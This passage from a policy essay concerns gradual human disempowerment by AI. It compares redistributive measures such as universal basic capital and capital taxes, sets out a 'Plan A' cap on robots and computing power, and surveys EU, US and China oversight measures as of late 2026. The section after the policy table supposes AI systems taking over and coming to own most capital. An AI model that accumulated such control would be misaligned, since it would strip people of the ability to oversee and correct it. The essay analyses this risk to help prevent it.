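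Governments could do some of this without waiting for other countries. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* proposes that they favour suppliers that keep training apprentices and require firms to report large job cuts related to AI. Paying suppliers a little more to keep human skills would be a form of insurance. Governments would be most likely to stop paying after many years without a problem, when the skills would also be hardest to rebuild.

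### Sharing the ownership and the income

Fallback skills wouldn't give people an income if machines did nearly all the work. In a 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies that could provide one. They conclude that the best policies share out the income from whatever is scarcest.

Once AI can do every essential task, people's work is no longer scarce. AI software isn't scarce either, because its owners can copy it. The chips and robots it runs on take much longer to make, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of this physical capital. A tax on capital would therefore keep raising money. A tax on the use of AI models could also raise useful amounts at first, but according to the survey, it would become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks.

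Suppose two people live entirely on income from capital, one on $190,000 a year and the other on $10,000. If the government taxes their income at 40% and splits the $80,000 equally, they end up with $154,000 and $46,000, and the gap between them shrinks from $180,000 to $108,000. But the richer person still owns 95% of the capital. If the government instead gave each of them an equal claim on 40% of the capital, their incomes would be the same as under the tax, and the poorer person would own 23% of the capital instead of 5%.

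Economists call the second policy universal basic capital. One version would make large companies transfer some of their shares to a public fund, in which everyone would have an equal stake. The survey says people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. It compares the main policies as follows:

| Policy | When the survey expects it to reduce inequality | What could weaken it |
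|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Under partial or full automation, if people can't sell their stakes | Owners moving capital abroad |
| Universal income from a tax on capital | Under partial or full automation, if payments rise with income from capital | Tax evasion, and owners lobbying for smaller payments |
| Permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue shared equally | Under partial or full automation | Poor monitoring of what companies build |
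| Universal income from taxes on land and energy | Probably under either, but less reliably | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Universal income from a tax on consumption | Mainly during the transition | AI using much of what the economy makes for purposes other than human consumption |
| Universal income from a tax on AI use | At most in the short run | Software's shrinking share of income |

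Most of these measures would work better if countries acted together. If one country taxed chips heavily and its neighbour didn't, companies would build their data centres in the neighbouring country. A government could partly avoid this by basing companies' contributions on what they sell in the country, since they can't move their customers. Land can't be moved either, which is the main reason to tax it. No country has yet adopted a permanent universal income, and the survey doesn't estimate how large the taxes or payments would need to be.

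The survey also assumes that AI doesn't take over. If AI systems came to own most of the capital, taxing the people who owned the rest would raise very little. Inequality among people might even fall, because the rich would have lost most of their capital, and a government that tracked only inequality could mistake this for success.

These policies are much better at preventing poverty than at keeping people in control. Public shares would give citizens a say only if the shares carried votes. If a state fund cast those votes, citizens would depend even more on a state that had little need of them. If citizens cast the votes themselves, they would have as much trouble monitoring AI managers as any other shareholder.

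### Limiting pace and scale

The permits in the table would also limit how many machines exist. Growiec and colleagues take the idea from "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and others. Under that plan, countries would agree to confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap its total production of robots and computing power. Companies would buy and trade permits to build within the cap, and everyone would receive part of the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

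A cap on AI would directly limit competition between machines and people for land and energy. In the earlier example of two competing populations, 100 AI units that each took up 0.2 units of human room left no room for humans. An agreement that capped AI at 25 units would leave room for five of the original ten humans, and a cap of 5 units would leave room for nine.

A cap means giving up everything the extra machines would have produced, so it is tempting to break. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. A worldwide cap would be easier to check than a ban on certain software, because chip factories are large, expensive and few. Robots would be harder to inspect for, because many ordinary factories could start making them. Governments would also have to agree on the cap before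 the uncapped industry became too valuable to give up.

### What is in force in late 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure, to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

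The United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures at the national level. According to the Associated Press, the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. Two proposed bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet members emergency powers over AI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. California's law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they manage severe risks, and New York's will do the same from January 2027.

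The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both governments said the purpose of the talks was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The quoted text sets no limits on AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

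Trump and Xi Jinping announced no major breakthrough when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

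None of these measures requires anyone to be able to work without AI. The EU's duty comes closest, but a hospital could have a working stop button and no staff who could do the job once the AI was stopped. Emergency powers to shut AI down would have the same weakness.

A European law on a different subject, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, does more about dependence. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave any technology supplier they rely on for critical work, and to test every year whether they could keep operating through a disruption. A bank can comply by planning to switch from one company's AI to another's, so the law protects banks from dependence on particular suppliers more than from dependence on AI in general. But it shows that lawmakers can require a whole industry to prepare to leave suppliers it relies on.

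### Has anyone found a plan?

Later work has filled some of the gaps Kulveit and colleagues identified. Moon and Boudreaux provided a way to measure who decides, Pistillo and colleagues designed tests for AI companies, and Growiec and colleagues worked out which taxes would still raise money after full automation. In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz still expected gradual disempowerment to be hard to prevent in armed forces, because people might not notice it until they had already given up their authority. They called for a formal definition before anything else.

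Plan A, as Growiec and colleagues describe it, comes closer to a complete plan than any of these. It would limit the number of machines, raise money from them and share that money among everyone. But it needs the United States and China to agree on a cap and let others check that they keep to it. So far, the two countries have agreed only to warn each other when something goes wrong.
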